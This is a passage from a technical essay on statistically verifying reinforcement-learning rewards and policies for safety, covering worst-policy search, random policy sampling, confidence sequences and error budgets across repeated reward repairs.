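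*RECREG* (2026) applies the check while an agent is still learning, using a model estimated from data. Its shield is a monitor that allows an action only if a check involving a safe backup policy permits it. To estimate a failure probability to within ε′, the method allows an error of ε′/2 for sampling and leaves the other half for errors in the model. Keeping the sampling error that small requires 2 ln(2/b)/ε′² simulated paths, which is again 18,445 for ε′ = 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to a single check. A 95 per cent guarantee covering 1,000 successive checks together would require about 53,000 paths per check.

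### Learning the worst policy

In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) try to test whether the probability of some bad event stays below a threshold under all policies. To do this, they look for the policy that makes the event most likely.

The search starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. It simulates a batch of runs and scores each state-action pair by the share of runs through that pair in which the bad event happened. It then shifts the policy towards the highest-scoring action in each state, while keeping some probability on the others, and repeats. At the end it makes the policy deterministic and tests it statistically. If the event is too likely, the policy is a counterexample. If not, the search restarts, and after T restarts without a counterexample it returns "Probably True".

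Henriques and colleagues set the number of restarts at

T = ln b / ln(1 − p),

where p is the chance that one search converges to a worst policy. This chance is an assumption, because the user doesn't know p. Their reported tests used ten restarts, which give 95 per cent confidence only if p is at least 26 per cent. If p is really 1 per cent, ten restarts miss the worst policy nine times out of ten. In two of the published cases, some repetitions of the whole procedure missed a counterexample that others found.

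The search scales to large models. In a model of 100 computer processes with about 10³¹ states, it took under two hours to find a policy with a violation probability of 0.987, close to the true maximum of 0.988. But D'Argenio and colleagues object that it doesn't converge to the true optimum in general, because an action that appears often in bad runs isn't necessarily the one that makes them most likely. They add that repeated hypothesis tests will eventually produce a false result. Hartmanns and Timmer, in *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for SMC*, also list the lack of error bounds as a drawback. A counterexample that survives a fresh test is good evidence, but a "Probably True" result is no more reliable than the guess at p.

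### Drawing policies at random

D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies instead of learning one. Storing a policy for 10¹⁰ states would take too much memory, so they represent each policy by a single integer. In each state, the program combines this integer with a description of the state, hashes the result, and uses the output to choose an action. The same integer always produces the same choices, and a new integer produces an unrelated policy.

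With M policies, all M estimates must be accurate together. The required number of runs for each is

n = [ln 2 − ln(1 − (1 − b)^(1/M))] / (2κ²),

which gives 18,445 for M = 1 and about 52,900 for M = 1,000. The number grows only with the logarithm of M, but 1,000 policies still take about 53 million runs. The "smart sampling" of the paper's title begins with a few runs per policy, discards the worse half, gives their share of the runs to the rest, and repeats. D'Argenio and colleagues calculate that this can cut the cost by a factor of more than n/(2 + log₂ n), where n is the number of runs for a single policy; for n = 18,445 that is over 1,100.

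Delahaye, Legay and Sedwards call a property "probably" satisfied if no sampled policy violates it, with a confidence that depends on the number of policies sampled. D'Argenio and colleagues are more careful, noting that the confidence in their formula applies to the sampled set, not to the true extremes. If a share g of all policies is bad, M random draws miss them all with probability (1 − g)ᴹ, and g is unknown. With the delivery robot's slightly wrong penalties, 1,023 of 14,348,907 policies outscored staying on the path, so a sample of 10,000 policies would miss all of them about half the time.

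Only near-optimal policies matter when testing a reward, so random policies are also the wrong population to test it on. The designer therefore has to estimate each policy's return and failure rate together. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends lightweight strategy sampling to several quantities and estimates which combinations are achievable.

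Estimating a policy's return takes more simulation runs than estimating its failure rate. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) can give only a relative error bound because its rewards have no known limits. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to a synthesised reward on a fixed scale, but it requires many runs. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, estimating one policy's return to within 0.1 takes about 295,000.

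The 2025 method gives sound guarantees in one direction. If a sampled policy has a high return and a high failure rate, the designer knows, with the stated confidence, that the combination is achievable and the reward is unsafe for a good optimiser. D'Argenio and colleagues show that this kind of sampling cannot give a corresponding upper limit in finite time, because the search may always have missed a better policy. On a benchmark with 2.7 billion states, their algorithms finished within 11 seconds, while an exact tool did not finish within its one-hour limit. They measure accuracy by the factor needed to stretch the combinations they found until these cover the true limit (1 is perfect). This factor varied widely, from between 1.01 and 1.08 on one model with 2,560 states to between 43.5 and 117 on another with 40.6 million.

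### A bound over every policy

The designer can get an upper limit by estimating the environment instead of the policies. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that she knows which transitions can happen but not how likely they are. The standard procedure in the paper counts transitions in simulated runs, computes an interval for each probability, and solves for the highest and lowest values consistent with all the intervals. These bounds hold for the best policy, even if nobody has simulated it.

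This can be combined with the rule certificate's bonus λ for violations. Let c mark the violations, and let U be an upper bound, over all policies and all transition probabilities in the intervals, on the value under the reward R + λc. If V̂ is a return that some policy is known to reach, every policy within α of the optimum has at most

(U − V̂ + α)/λ

discounted violations. With U = 10.2, V̂ = 10, α = 0.1 and λ = 5, this is 0.06. It is a statement about the reward, since it covers every near-optimal policy. The drawback is the table of transitions, which has an entry for every state, action and possible next state and is therefore too big for the robot with ten sensors. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers another search with a provable error guarantee, based on Q-learning with confidence bounds, but ordinary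 Q-learning also keeps a number for each state and action.

### Training runs are a sample too

A designer with a problem too large for such tables can ask the narrower question of how likely a new agent trained on this reward is to be unsafe. Training depends on random starting weights and exploration, so each run draws one policy from a distribution. Unlike randomly chosen policies, these have been optimised for the reward she wants to test.

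If 20 independently trained agents all pass a perfect test, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of training runs that produce unsafe agents is still about 14 per cent. If that share is u, the chance that all 20 pass is (1 − u)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when u = 0.139. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent requires 59 agents, all passing, and lowering it to 1 per cent requires 299.

Testing each agent more thoroughly hardly changes this. If she gives each one the 2,995-run test, an agent with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent passes at most 5 per cent of the time, and the bound on u rises only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. It would be a serious mistake to pool the results into 59,900 clean runs and claim a failure rate below 0.005 per cent for future agents, because runs of the same agent aren't independent draws from the training process. If one training run in ten produced an agent that always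 fails, 20 training runs would produce no such agent 12 per cent of the time, and all 59,900 simulations could be clean.

The bound applies to only one training procedure, because a new algorithm or a longer training run gives a different distribution over policies. For example, the repaired insulin reward failed only when training ran for longer.

### Testing again after each repair

Suppose the designer runs the 2,995-run test after each repair and stops when a policy passes. If ten successive repairs all leave the failure rate at 0.1 per cent, each policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

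Reusing the same simulated runs is worse. Once the designer has adjusted the reward to remove the failures under a particular set of random disturbances, the next policy may do well on those disturbances and no better on others. The runs have become training data, and correcting the confidence level cannot restore their independence. Fresh runs solve this problem, but the 40 per cent risk from making ten attempts remains, so she also has to divide the allowed error among the attempts.

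If she knows there will be at most ten rounds, she can allow an error of 0.5 per cent in each. If she doesn't know, she can give each round a fixed fraction of the remaining error allowance, as D'Argenio and colleagues (2025) do for successive batches of policies. With a fraction of one half, the first round gets 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

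| Fresh runs in every round | Runs in round 1 | Runs in round 10 | Chance of a false pass in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2,995 | 2,995 | 40% |
| Equal split over ten rounds | 5,296 | 5,296 | at most 5% |
| Half the remaining allowance | 3,688 | 9,923 | at most 5% |

Splitting the error allowance among the candidates is enough by itself only if they all exist before the test. The designer could train a policy for each of ten rewards, run them all against the same 5,296 sets of disturbances, and keep any that pass, because adding up error probabilities doesn't require the tests to be independent. If a test result influences the next reward, she needs new runs to test that reward's policy. The 2025 algorithms follow the same principle by using one set of runs to pick promising policies and a new set to evaluate them.

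The actual confidence can also fall below the stated level while she tests a single policy. Kueffner and colleagues note that most earlier methods of this kind compute an interval, check whether it is narrow enough, and collect more data if it isn't, using the full confidence level each time. They show that with a suitably chosen stopping time, the final interval can exclude the true value with probability one. They instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with the stated confidence all contain the true value. Because it exploits the overlap between successive samples, it is less wasteful than splitting the error among them, and their implementation needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best.

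A confidence sequence for one policy's failure rate doesn't apply after the reward is repaired, because the old runs came from the old policy. Intervals for the transition probabilities remain valid, because changing the reward doesn't change the environment. A designer whose problem is small enough for a transition table can therefore reuse all her data for every new reward without dividing the error allowance further.
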